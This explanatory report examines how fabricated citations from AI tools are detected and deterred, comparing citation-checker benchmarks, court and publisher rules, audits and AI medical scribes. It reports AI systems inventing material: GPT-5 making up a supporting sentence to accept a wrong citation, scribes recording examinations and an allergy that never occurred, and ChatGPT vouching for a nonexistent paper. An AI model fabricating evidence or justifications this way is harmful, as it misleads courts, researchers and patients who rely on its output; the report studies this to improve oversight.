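Liu and colleagues tested checkers on all five types of false citation with a benchmark called LePhantomCite. It contains 1,000 short excerpts from real appellate briefs and 300 short AI-written statements of what a case decided. These texts include 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which are false. The researchers made most of the false ones by altering real citations.

GPT-5 ran as an agent, meaning it could take up to 30 steps per text to search CourtListener and the web before giving a verdict. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was also tested, with the newer model Opus 4.8.

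| Measure | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall, misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall, all types | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

The F1 score combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number:

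F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. GPT-5's recall was high, so its F1 score of 55.0% must come from poor precision. About 59 of every 100 flags it raised were false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the false citations. Which checker is better depends on whether it is worse to miss a fabrication or to waste time looking up a real citation.

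Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 real citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as false, Claude Code flagged 10.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, flagged 65.9%.

The 100% for non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks because Liu and colleagues invented those citations using series of law reports that don't exist. *Harlow* cites a real series and would be harder to dismiss. The texts were also short, with a median of two citations each, yet GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

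Both agents did worst on wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of court opinions often lack the official page numbers. But models also miss these errors when they have the page's text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma had swapped in an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs when the case was right and the page was wrong.

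In one example, Verma paired a claim about the rule that courts must read a company's statements in context with a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, inventing a supporting sentence and attributing it to the page. About two-thirds of GPT-5's missed errors came with a similar invented justification. A stricter prompt raised the share of wrong pages GPT-5 caught in court opinions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but also raised the share of correct citations it flagged from 11.6% to 16.9%.

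A simple text search could have caught many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples included a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the page. However, a text search would also flag genuine quotations with altered punctuation or scanning errors.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York Court of Appeals decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to classify each claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or not addressed. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, but it was used to help build the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. Across all seven, the models wrongly marked 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of the unaddressed claims as supported. Many AI misrepresentations are of the second kind, attributing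 a plausible point to a case that never discusses it.

Some of the apparent errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision cited the traffic law only by number. Demir and Canbaz counted the claim as unsupported because the models had to rely on information about the statute that wasn't in the decision. A lawyer checking a brief might reasonably accept the claim.

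These tests predate the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better, though newer or larger models have not reliably caught more errors. In Verma's test, Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer than GPT-5.

### Tests on scholarly references

Developers of reference checkers often report only recall, the share of false citations a tool catches. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* flagged 94 of the 100 false citations from the NeurIPS audit, mostly because the authors didn't match. But the test contained no real references, so a program that flagged every citation would have caught all 100.

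Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on 104 references from three documents, including 33 that were false or had serious errors.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

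The sample is small, but every tool wrongly flagged at least 28% of the real references. Badalova and Mayr blame extraction errors, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a larger test, in which false-alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. A program that only checked whether each DOI worked had the lowest rate, but it caught just 22% of the false references. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised the share of false references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of real references it flagged from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from one database and present in another.

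A two-stage design did much better. A rule-based program settled the clear cases and passed the rest to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as that model, recall was 99% and the false-alarm rate was 3.7%. But Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper limit.

Recent papers are especially likely to cause false alarms. GPT-5.1 without a search tool wrongly flagged 76% of real references from 2024 and 2025, because many were too new to be in its training data.

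Checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, all in methods and reporting rather than citations, and had eleven AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement about whether the study had reported all its measures. A citation checker similarly has nothing to look up when a claim has no citation, as in *Couvrette*, where the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims.

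Combining several systems also means reading more output. The eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including repeats, and Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very good checker raises mostly false alarms when nearly all the references are real. Suppose a checker catches 95% of nonexistent references and wrongly flags only 1% of real ones, a lower false-alarm rate than any of the reference checkers above achieved. For PubMed Central in August 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references, or 27 in 10,000, did not exist. The checker would flag about 26 of those 27 and about 100 of the 9,973 real references, so about one in five of its 126 flags would be right.

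In general, if a share *b* of references is false, and the checker has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.26% for half the flags in this example to be right. Raising recall to 100% would hardly increase the share of correct flags.

The same checker is far more reliable on a document already under suspicion. The table applies the formula to this imaginary checker and to some of the systems Kim and colleagues tested. The last column assumes that a quarter of the references are false, as an opponent might assume after finding one fabrication in a brief.

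| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 0.27% are false | Precision if 25% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary checker | 95% | 1% | 20% | 97% |
| Two-stage design with Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 3.7% | 7% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 48% | 5.0% | 3% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no search | 91% | 15.4% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 97% | 47.8% | 0.5% | 40% |

The precision figures in the fourth column are only a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues count real papers with wrong details as false and Zhao and colleagues do not. But large audits have also found that many suspicious references are not fabricated. In Denny and colleagues' audit, only about 6% of the suspicious references were fabrications.

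A checker with low precision can still be useful. At six minutes per lookup, a person could go through the imaginary checker's 126 flags in under 13 hours, or about half an hour for each fabrication found. Looking up all 10,000 references would take 1,000 hours. But automatic penalties would be unfair, because an honest paper with 40 real references would have a 33% chance of getting at least one flag.

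### Paywalls and contaminated databases

A tool can usually check that a paywalled paper exists, because the title and authors are free to look up, but it needs the text to judge whether the paper supports a claim. *CiteLLM* (2026) describes a tool that favours open-access papers for this reason, and *RefVerifier* (2026) points out that some of the datasets for testing such tools contain only abstracts. If a claim concerns a detail of the method that the abstract doesn't mention, a checker with only the abstract can't tell whether the paper includes it.

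A citation checker might itself invent the text of a cited work if it can't find that text. The system in *DeepSciVerify* (2026) has a language model search the web for an abstract when its other sources fail, with instructions to return nothing rather than make one up.

US court opinions are public, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial services charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues. About a fifth of the opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. CanLII, the free Canadian database, is more complete, but Liu and colleagues report that it did not allow automated agents to use it.

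Quotations from interviews are harder still, because software can't check them without the reporter's recording or notes.

Databases can also contain fabrications, such as the entries that Google Scholar creates from other papers' reference lists. Tay points out that these entries then collect citations like any other. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the nonexistent paper with 43 citations, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it.

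GPT-5 used the same kind of evidence in Liu and colleagues' test, this time correctly. CourtListener had no match for *Walters v. Benedict College*, a real 2006 decision, so GPT-5 searched the web and accepted the case because a federal court document cited it. A citation elsewhere is good evidence that an obscure work exists, unless people have been copying fabrications from one another. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it would also pass a fabrication that other authors had copied.

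Tay reports that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two other large indexes, don't create entries from unmatched references. A checker that relied on them alone wouldn't be misled by such entries, but it would raise more false alarms because they miss some real works that Google Scholar includes.

### Who should run the checker and review its flags

The person who used the AI is the best one to run a checker first. Someone who has read a source can usually produce it within minutes, so they can resolve a false alarm quickly and without facing an accusation. Self-represented litigants benefit less, because they often can't open the commercial databases they would need to confirm that a flagged citation is real.

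But users who skip their own checks may also skip the software, so gatekeepers and opponents have reason to run it themselves. Conferences can scan every submission and investigate only what the software flags, as ICLR did, and Liu and colleagues suggest that law clerks could do the same with briefs.

Kim and colleagues call a flag raised after submission "an accusation against a named author" and recommend treating it as a prompt for human review. Denny and colleagues had a second person search for any reference that the first could not find. In court, the simplest test is often to ask the lawyer for a copy of the decision. The judge did this in *Mata*, but the lawyers supplied fabricated copies.

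Whoever reviews a flag should open the source instead of relying on the checker's explanation, since GPT-5 made up supporting text in Verma's test. A clerk or librarian can confirm that a case or paper doesn't exist, but identifying a misstated holding or research finding takes someone who knows the subject, and even experts sometimes disagree. Verma had three legal analysts independently judge ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs. All three agreed on nine of the citations from opinions and eight of those from briefs.

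A clean report calls for similar caution, because it covers only the kinds of error the checker can detect. Buyers may struggle to find out what those are, since many checkers are proprietary and, as *CiteAudit* (2026) points out, outsiders can't reproduce their results. A checker's performance can also change without warning. When Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026, it wrongly flagged 7.2% of real references. In September, the model with that name wrongly flagged 15.4%.

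## Designing oversight that does not depend on the user

Software does nothing for users who never run it. Liu and colleagues argue that courts should invest in verification and stop waiting for users or AI models to improve. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some users will not check their sources, whatever the rule.
2. Warnings and penalties have not stopped the growth in recorded cases.
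3. Other people can check at a bearable cost.
4. So the system should catch fabrications even when the user does not.

### Whether some users will never check

A few examples are enough to support the claim about users. Sullivan & Cromwell trained its lawyers and still filed false citations. Kathleen Wilson filed new fabrications two months after apologising for the last ones. Other users are willing to check but can't. One Canadian tribunal thought that confirming a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free database. Liu and colleagues point out that no free US database is as complete, so US courts can't assume that people without lawyers can check cases as easily.

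The choice of rule still matters. A lawyer can falsely claim to have checked a brief without anyone noticing. A lawyer can also ignore a rule that requires a copy of every cited decision, but a clerk can then see at once that a copy is missing, before anyone relies on the citation.

### Whether penalties have failed

Warnings have not ended the problem. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, describes giving lawyers much the same reminder every year from 2023 to 2026. Courts have also made the consequences more serious. Calvert reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let Michael Morgan appear in a case, partly because of the sanctions in *Wadsworth*, the Wyoming hoverboard case. The judge saw no sign that Morgan had learned from the mistake.

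Of the 2,203 matters that Demir found in Charlotin's database in October 2026, 1,264 dated from that year. This could have happened even if penalties work, because more people now use AI. Suppose litigants file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year, and 1% contain a fabrication. The next year they file 60,000, but penalties lead more users to check their work, and the share falls to 0.5%. The number of affected briefs still triples, from 100 to 300. Recorded cases could also rise because judges look harder for fabrications or write about them more often.

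Nobody knows how many briefs litigants write with AI, so nobody can calculate the real rate of fabrication. The growth is also in doubt, because Liu and colleagues plot a cumulative total, which can only go up, while Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026. If that fall is real, penalties and better AI may both have contributed.

The argument doesn't depend on the growth, though. After three years of warnings and fines, courts around the world were still issuing hundreds of decisions a quarter about false AI output, which is enough reason to look for other measures to add to penalties.

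### Whether others can afford to check

Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each, and 100 of the 20,000 citations are fabricated. At six minutes per lookup, checking every citation by hand would take 2,000 hours. Software that catches 95% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of real citations would flag 294 citations, which a clerk could check in about 29 hours. If the software wrongly flagged 15% of real citations, which is closer to the rate for some of the tested checkers, the clerk would need about 308 hours.

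The court can avoid much of that work by making the filer answer each flag, but this also burdens honest filers. A brief with 20 real citations would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate, and a 96% chance at the 15% rate. A lawyer with Westlaw can clear a flag in minutes, but a self-represented litigant may have to visit a law library, and might drop a valid citation instead. Liu and colleagues worry that people without lawyers could give up on AI if courts keep raising penalties without giving them a way to check.

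Clients can also suffer for errors they didn't make. The plaintiff in *Lacey* lost her request for documents because of her lawyers' brief.

Outside checks for non-existent sources are affordable if the software raises few false flags and the court lets people respond to flags for free. It is much less clear that checks for misstated holdings are affordable, because someone has to read each decision and judge whether the filing describes it accurately.

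### Whether users would relax

If lawyers know that the court will screen their briefs, they may check less themselves. How much this matters depends on what the screening can catch. Suppose AI tools give lawyers 100 non-existent cases and 100 misstated holdings, and the lawyers miss 20% of each, so 40 errors get through without screening. The court then adds software that catches 95% of the non-existent cases but can't detect misstated holdings.

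| Invented example | Non-existent cases that get through | Misstated holdings that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening, users miss 20% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Screening, users still miss 20% | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Screening, users miss 40% | 2 | 40 | 42 |

If users become careless enough to miss 40%, the court ends up with slightly more errors than before, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Nobody has measured whether users react this way, though Roxanne Bonar said she assumed the trial court had checked the citations in *Torres Campos*, the dispute over the dog. But screening also makes the court more likely to catch a careless lawyer, and a lawyer who expects a fine may check more. A court that wants lawyers to check more should penalise the fabrications its software finds and tell lawyers which errors the software can't detect.

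### What the premises support

The premises justify adding outside checks, but not relieving users of the duty to check. In the earlier invented example, users removed 800 of 1,000 fabrications, and opponents and judges caught 65% of the remaining 200, so 70 escaped. If users stopped checking and opponents and judges still caught 65%, 350 would escape. The actual number would probably be higher, because opponents and judges would face five times as many fabrications with the same staff.

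A more modest conclusion is that one careless user should not be enough to get *Harlow* into a judgment. That requires several checks that don't all miss the same errors.

### When layers of checking add up

If three checkers each catch 70% of fabrications, and their misses are independent, the share that escapes all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that 20% of fabrications are on side points that none of the three ever opens. Each still catches 70% overall, which means catching 87.5% of the fabrications on central points. The share that escapes is now

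0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202, or about 20%.

Testing the checkers one at a time would give the same 70% in both situations, even though more than seven times as many fabrications escape in the second. Adding a fourth checker with the same habits would barely help, since 20.0% would still escape. Adding software that opens every citation but catches only half of all fabrications would cut the figure to about 10%. When choosing another checker, it is often more useful to ask what it opens that the others don't than how accurate it is.

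Checkers often miss the same errors. AALRR's *A Plaintiff a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, a law firm's account of *Torres Campos*, notes that neither the parties nor the trial court verified the false cases before the court entered its order. Peer review may now have the same problem. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. If an author and a reviewer rely on similar models, the reviewer's model may fail to detect fabrications by the author's model.

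Extra layers also add false alarms. If three independent checkers each wrongly flag 5% of real citations, and any one flag triggers an inquiry, about 14% of real citations will be investigated. Requiring two checkers to agree before anyone investigates reduces false alarms but misses more fabrications. If two independent checkers each catch 70% of fabrications, both will flag only 49% of them.

### The designs compared

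The designs differ in who has to act and which errors they can expose.

| Design | Who acts | What it would catch | Main cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The user | Nothing directly, but it makes penalties easier to impose | A few minutes for careful users | Florida; California from 2027 |
| Links or copies of sources | The user, then a clerk or editor | Non-existent sources, and false quotations if someone searches the copy | Access to databases | The linked citations in *Ko v. Li* |
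| Screening on arrival | A court, publisher or conference | Mostly non-existent sources and mismatched names | False alarms | ICLR and some publishers |
| Random audits | Staff with no stake in the result | All types, but only in the sample | Staff time | Researchers' audits of papers |
| Planted errors | Whoever manages the checkers | Nothing directly, but they show what checkers miss | Time, and the risk that a planted error escapes | Tests of software |
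| Alerts | The person quoted or cited | False quotations and publications under real names | Unwanted messages and leaks | Google Scholar's citation alerts |
| Fees or rewards | Opponents and readers | Whatever they have reason to open | False accusations | Fee awards in US courts |
| Checks inside AI tools | The developer | False sources in that tool's output | Slower answers and more refusals | Tools that search before answering |

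### Rules that rely on a promise

The certificate that the Fifth Circuit considered and dropped in 2024 would have been only a promise by the filer. It would have required a human to approve the citations and any AI-generated legal analysis, according to the wording quoted in King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). In *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt a special rule "at this time" and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse a false filing.

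The refusal looks reasonable in light of later events. Every brief in *Withers* already had two lawyers' signatures, and another certificate would only have required them to sign again.

Since 15 June 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026) has treated anyone who signs a filing as representing that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The wording doesn't mention AI, and it covers self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissing the case. Signers vouch for the general merit of a document only to the best of their knowledge, but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification.

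Under this wording, a Florida judge only needs to establish that the case doesn't exist, and doesn't have to settle whether the filer used AI. Heather Hersh and Cassie Preston both denied or played down their use of AI, and the courts had to spend time on those denials. It is less clear whether a real case with a misstated holding counts as "accurately cited". Texas has proposed a broader version, in which signers would also represent that their quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to Demir.

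The Florida court also barred local courts from requiring people to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, because several circuits had adopted conflicting rules. California took the opposite approach with Senate Bill 574. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to TypeLaw's *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI* (2026). The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the bill as a way to keep lawyers responsible for legal work. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) requires lawyers to tell the court whenever they have used generative AI on a document they submit. It also prohibits any citation that a responsible lawyer has not "personally verified".

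An earlier draft of the bill required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation, as Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) explains. Without the word "read", a lawyer could argue that running a citation checker is enough. A checker would catch *Harlow* but not a real case that the lawyer has misdescribed. The clause also mentions only attorneys, so it does not seem to cover the self-represented litigants who make up most of the US entries in Charlotin's database.

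The clause belongs to a section of California law that gives filers 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged document before sanctions proceed. This lowers the penalty for admitting a fabrication, so lawyers have less reason to hide one. But if the lawyer corrects the brief in time, the opponent may get nothing for finding the error, and the public may never hear of it. The number of recorded cases in California could therefore fall even if fabrications remain as common as before.

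Under disclosure rules, judges can't easily tell who has failed to disclose, so a careless user who says nothing may attract less scrutiny than a careful one who complies. Neither Florida nor California has results yet, because Florida's rule is less than six months old and California's is not in force.

### Links, copies and screening

Requiring links or copies lets people other than the user check the sources. Justice Myers discovered the first problems in *Ko v. Li* by following the lawyer's own links. A copy is better than a link for checking quotations, because a clerk can search it for the quoted words. A copy doesn't prove that a decision is real, since the lawyers in *Mata* submitted fabricated ones, but producing a whole fake decision takes deliberate effort or remarkable carelessness.

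Journals could go further and stop authors from typing out references. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report about Topaz's audit suggested that authors supply only a DOI for each reference, and that the publisher take the title and authors from Crossref, a registry of published works. Authors could still cite the wrong paper for a claim, but they could not easily cite one that doesn't exist. Books, reports and older works without a DOI would need a different check, and fabricated references might shift to those kinds of works.

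Screening is spreading among publishers and conferences. ICLR and ACL both reject submissions with confirmed false references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns articles with problem references to their authors, and usually rejects an article if more than a small proportion of its references are affected. PLOS was still exploring a system for all its journals. Topaz and his colleagues want publishers to screen every paper before peer review, and to check the papers they have already published.

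None of these organisations has published figures comparing fabrications before and after it began screening. The number of papers they reject would not show whether screening works, because returning a paper can hide the problem. An author who learns that a reference is false can replace it with a real paper on the same subject without reading it. The new reference passes the software, leaving a misrepresentation that is harder to detect than the original fabrication. Christopher Rudge suspected something similar when Deloitte replaced the false references in its report.

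Publishers can reduce this risk by asking authors to quote the passage that supports the claim, at least for references that have already failed a check. They also have to decide how harshly to punish an author. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly to make authors more careful. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two false references are incidental to the findings, a rule that would cover many of the papers in his audit. Automatic retraction would give authors a stronger reason to check their references, but it would also discourage them from reporting errors they discover later.

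Newsroom editors can easily screen new writers, for instance by asking for a video call, which "Daniel Robson" refused. But a call would not stop a trusted reporter from printing an invented quotation. To catch that, editors would have to ask for the recording or notes, or contact the person quoted. Rules also work only if someone applies them, as *Wired* found with Margaux Blanchard's story.

### Random audits and planted errors

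An auditor could pick briefs at random and check every citation, including those on side points. Checking 5% of the 1,000 briefs in the earlier example would take about 100 hours. A lawyer who files 40 briefs a year would have an 87% chance of at least one audit, which is probably enough to change habits. A self-represented litigant who files three documents in a single lawsuit would have a 14% chance, so audits would deter law firms much more.

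Random audits would also show how common fabrications are, which recorded cases cannot. If auditors checked 1,000 randomly chosen briefs and found fabrications in 30, the true share would probably lie between about 2% and 4%. A court could repeat the audit a year later to see whether its rules were working.

Naito recommends planting errors as a way to notice when reviewers are becoming less careful. Suppose a publisher adds 50 false references to manuscripts, and its staff find 20 of them, along with 12 genuine fabrications. Since they caught 40% of the planted references, the publisher can estimate that there are about 30 genuine fabrications in total, 18 of them still hidden. Planting errors avoids the main problem with comparing opponents and judges, because the publisher knows how many errors it planted.

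The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, because staff will seem better at catching errors than they are. A court can't put false cases into a live dispute, so it would have to use old briefs. Before buying citation software, a court could test it on the planted errors in LePhantomCite, a use that Liu and colleagues suggest for their benchmark.

### Alerts and rewards

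Alerts can expose fabrications because a falsely named person can recognise them without a database. Google Scholar already does this by accident, as when it alerted Guillaume Cabanac to a paper he had never published in *Nature*. A publisher could email every cited author before publication, and a newspaper could send people their quotations. Neither would help with an invented expert, because there would be nobody to contact. A paper with 40 references and three authors each would generate 120 emails, and recipients would learn to ignore most of them. Journalists also have good reasons not to show sources a story in advance, since a source may try to take back a true quotation.

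Rewards would encourage people to look for fabrications where they currently have no reason to. In the earlier example, an opponent's lawyer would not spend $40 checking a side point with a 1% chance of being fabricated, because exposing it was worth only $2,000. The court would have to add a reward of more than $2,000 per fabrication to make the check worthwhile. If better AI models cut the chance to 0.1%, the reward would have to exceed $38,000. The reward needed per fabrication therefore rises as fabrications become rarer, while the cost of running software over a brief stays about the same.

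A reward could also lead people to make weak accusations, or to hold back fabrications they have found until reporting them pays more. Joel MacMull, by contrast, warned the other lawyer first in *Flycatcher*. Repaying people for the time they spent finding and dealing with a confirmed fabrication, as the Arizona court did in *Montes*, avoids the worst of these problems.

### Checks inside the AI tool

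A check inside the AI tool reaches even careless users, and it works before anyone else spends time on the citation. Liu and colleagues want developers to build citation checks into free chatbots, which many self-represented litigants use. They also suggest that chatbots decline legal questions they can't handle or pass them to a stronger model.

Demir tested a design in which a text-generating model chose the holding of a cited case and a second, cheaper model gave a probability for each option. Accepting an answer only when both models chose the same option halved the number of wrong citations. This rule withholds an answer whenever the models disagree, unlike a rule that needs two checkers to agree before raising a flag. The remaining questions went to a person, including some for which the right answer had already been available.

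Developers can't solve the whole problem this way. Their tools can check only their own output, and a user can edit a checked citation or copy it next to a different claim. Demir also cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and an October 2026 case in which someone took legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Users may check less when the tool belongs to a legal database they trust.

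### Stopping a caught fabrication from spreading

Database companies can also limit the damage after someone else has caught a fabrication. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis put a warning on decisions that discuss false citations and remove the links from those citations. Both have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation, and in June 2026 Lexis was introducing a system to prevent this. Encouragingly, three years after *Mata*, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, the best-known fake case in it, and that court did so in a decision about the dangers of AI.

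Scholarly databases have no equivalent that works as well. Topaz and his colleagues want indexing services to attach warnings to false references so that later authors see them. The warnings would help most where Google Scholar has created an entry for a paper that doesn't exist, but here too somebody has to catch the reference first.

### Limiting what reviewers receive

All these designs assume that checkers have time to do their work. Naito proposes protecting that time without judging whether any submission is true. If *V* is the number of submissions, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the time reviewers have, proper review is possible only when

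*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

AI lets people submit more and longer documents, so the reviewing work can grow by a percentage each year, while institutions usually add reviewers a few at a time. If the work takes up half of the reviewers' time today and grows by 30% a year, it will exceed their capacity in about 2.6 years. Doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only another 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, which is why Naito wants to limit submissions.

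The proposal limits how many submissions each verified person can make. It estimates how much work a submission will cause with a score based on countable features, such as a brief's length and number of authorities. The institution also caps reviewers' hours, so a flood of submissions creates a queue instead of rushed reviews.

The score is the product of one ratio for each feature. Each ratio is the submission's count divided by the usual count in its field, or one if that is larger. With equal weights, a brief of twice the usual length with twice the usual number of authorities scores four. A submission above the threshold must meet an extra requirement before it joins the queue. Naito doesn't want this to be a fee, which rich submitters could easily pay, and gives the example of hours of waiting at an office that checks identity. The paper doesn't recommend this version, because it would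 be especially hard on disabled people and those who live far away.

In 100,000 simulations, the combined design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. But Naito had to assume most of the inputs. If people learned to get around the score within about six years, the design usually lost its advantage. Even when it worked, reviewers lacked the capacity to handle about half of the demand in year ten in the median simulation.

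arXiv has adopted a simple form of the idea. In 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer review, and in 2026 it limited each submitter to two submissions a month. Naito gives no results for either policy.

The proposal addresses only part of the problem of fabricated citations. It would miss a short brief with one invented case, because the brief's length would not be unusual. Reviewers given more time might not spend it on references, since most of the reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed didn't check them thoroughly. Naito rejects AI checks on content because an institution would also have to verify the checker. That is a fair objection to letting software decide what is true, but looking up whether a case exists is much simpler, and a person can confirm the few that fail. A court could use software to screen citations and save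 the protected hours for judging holdings.

### Work with no opponent and few readers

Medical notes are a hard test for these designs because no opposing party, editor or reviewer checks them. An AI scribe drafts a note from the audio of a consultation, the clinician signs it, and often nobody reads it closely until another clinician has to rely on it.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. Some were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 of them. AI models checked the 565 resulting notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors. The 5,898 that seemed important enough each went through two more reviews by different AI models, which were told to reject any finding they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements. This process confirmed 618 findings, some of them duplicates,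 in 177 notes (31.3%).

Many of the errors were fabrications. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. One called a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug, when the patient's name was inaudible. Another recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer was inaudible, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Access to patient records might have prevented some invented names and dates, but the scribes had none. Excluding errors in names and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

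The 31.3% also depends on how strict the panel was. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the models a lenient instruction, the share of sampled findings it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes had a failure. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples of the confirmed findings and upheld 32 of 33, so most of the 618 are probably real. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings mixed into those samples to be real errors, which suggests that the panel was too strict or that clinicians tend to accept any error pointed out to them.

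The audit covers unsigned drafts, so it doesn't show how many errors clinicians would have caught. Clinicians have an advantage over a lawyer with an unfamiliar citation, because they were present and know whether they examined the patient. But if the 31.3% rate held in a normal clinic, a doctor with 25 notes to sign in a day would have about eight to correct.

Certification adds little here, because clinicians already vouch for the note by signing it. Fees for opponents are irrelevant. Linking each sentence of the note to the matching part of the recording would work better, since an invented examination would have nothing to link to. Linking would not expose omissions, which made up 23% of the findings. A second AI model could screen for omissions by comparing the whole recording with the note, although the effect of the panel's instructions shows how much the number of flags would depend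 on the chosen standard.

Planted errors would help a clinic compare products, but they may not represent ordinary work. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios with deliberate traps, and 18.3% of the resulting notes had a confirmed failure, compared with 43.4% of the notes from recorded UK consultations. Developers could also make the scribe leave a gap when it can't hear a name or an answer, which would have prevented the aspirin allergy error.

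In medicine, the patient is the closest equivalent to a person who has been falsely quoted. A clinic could send patients their notes and ask them to report anything that didn't happen. Many would recognise a false allergy or an examination that never took place, but fewer would notice a wrong dose, and the sickest patients might not read the notes at all. For random audits, a clinic would also have to keep the recordings, despite the risk to privacy, because once it deletes them, only the clinician and the patient can say whether an examination took place.
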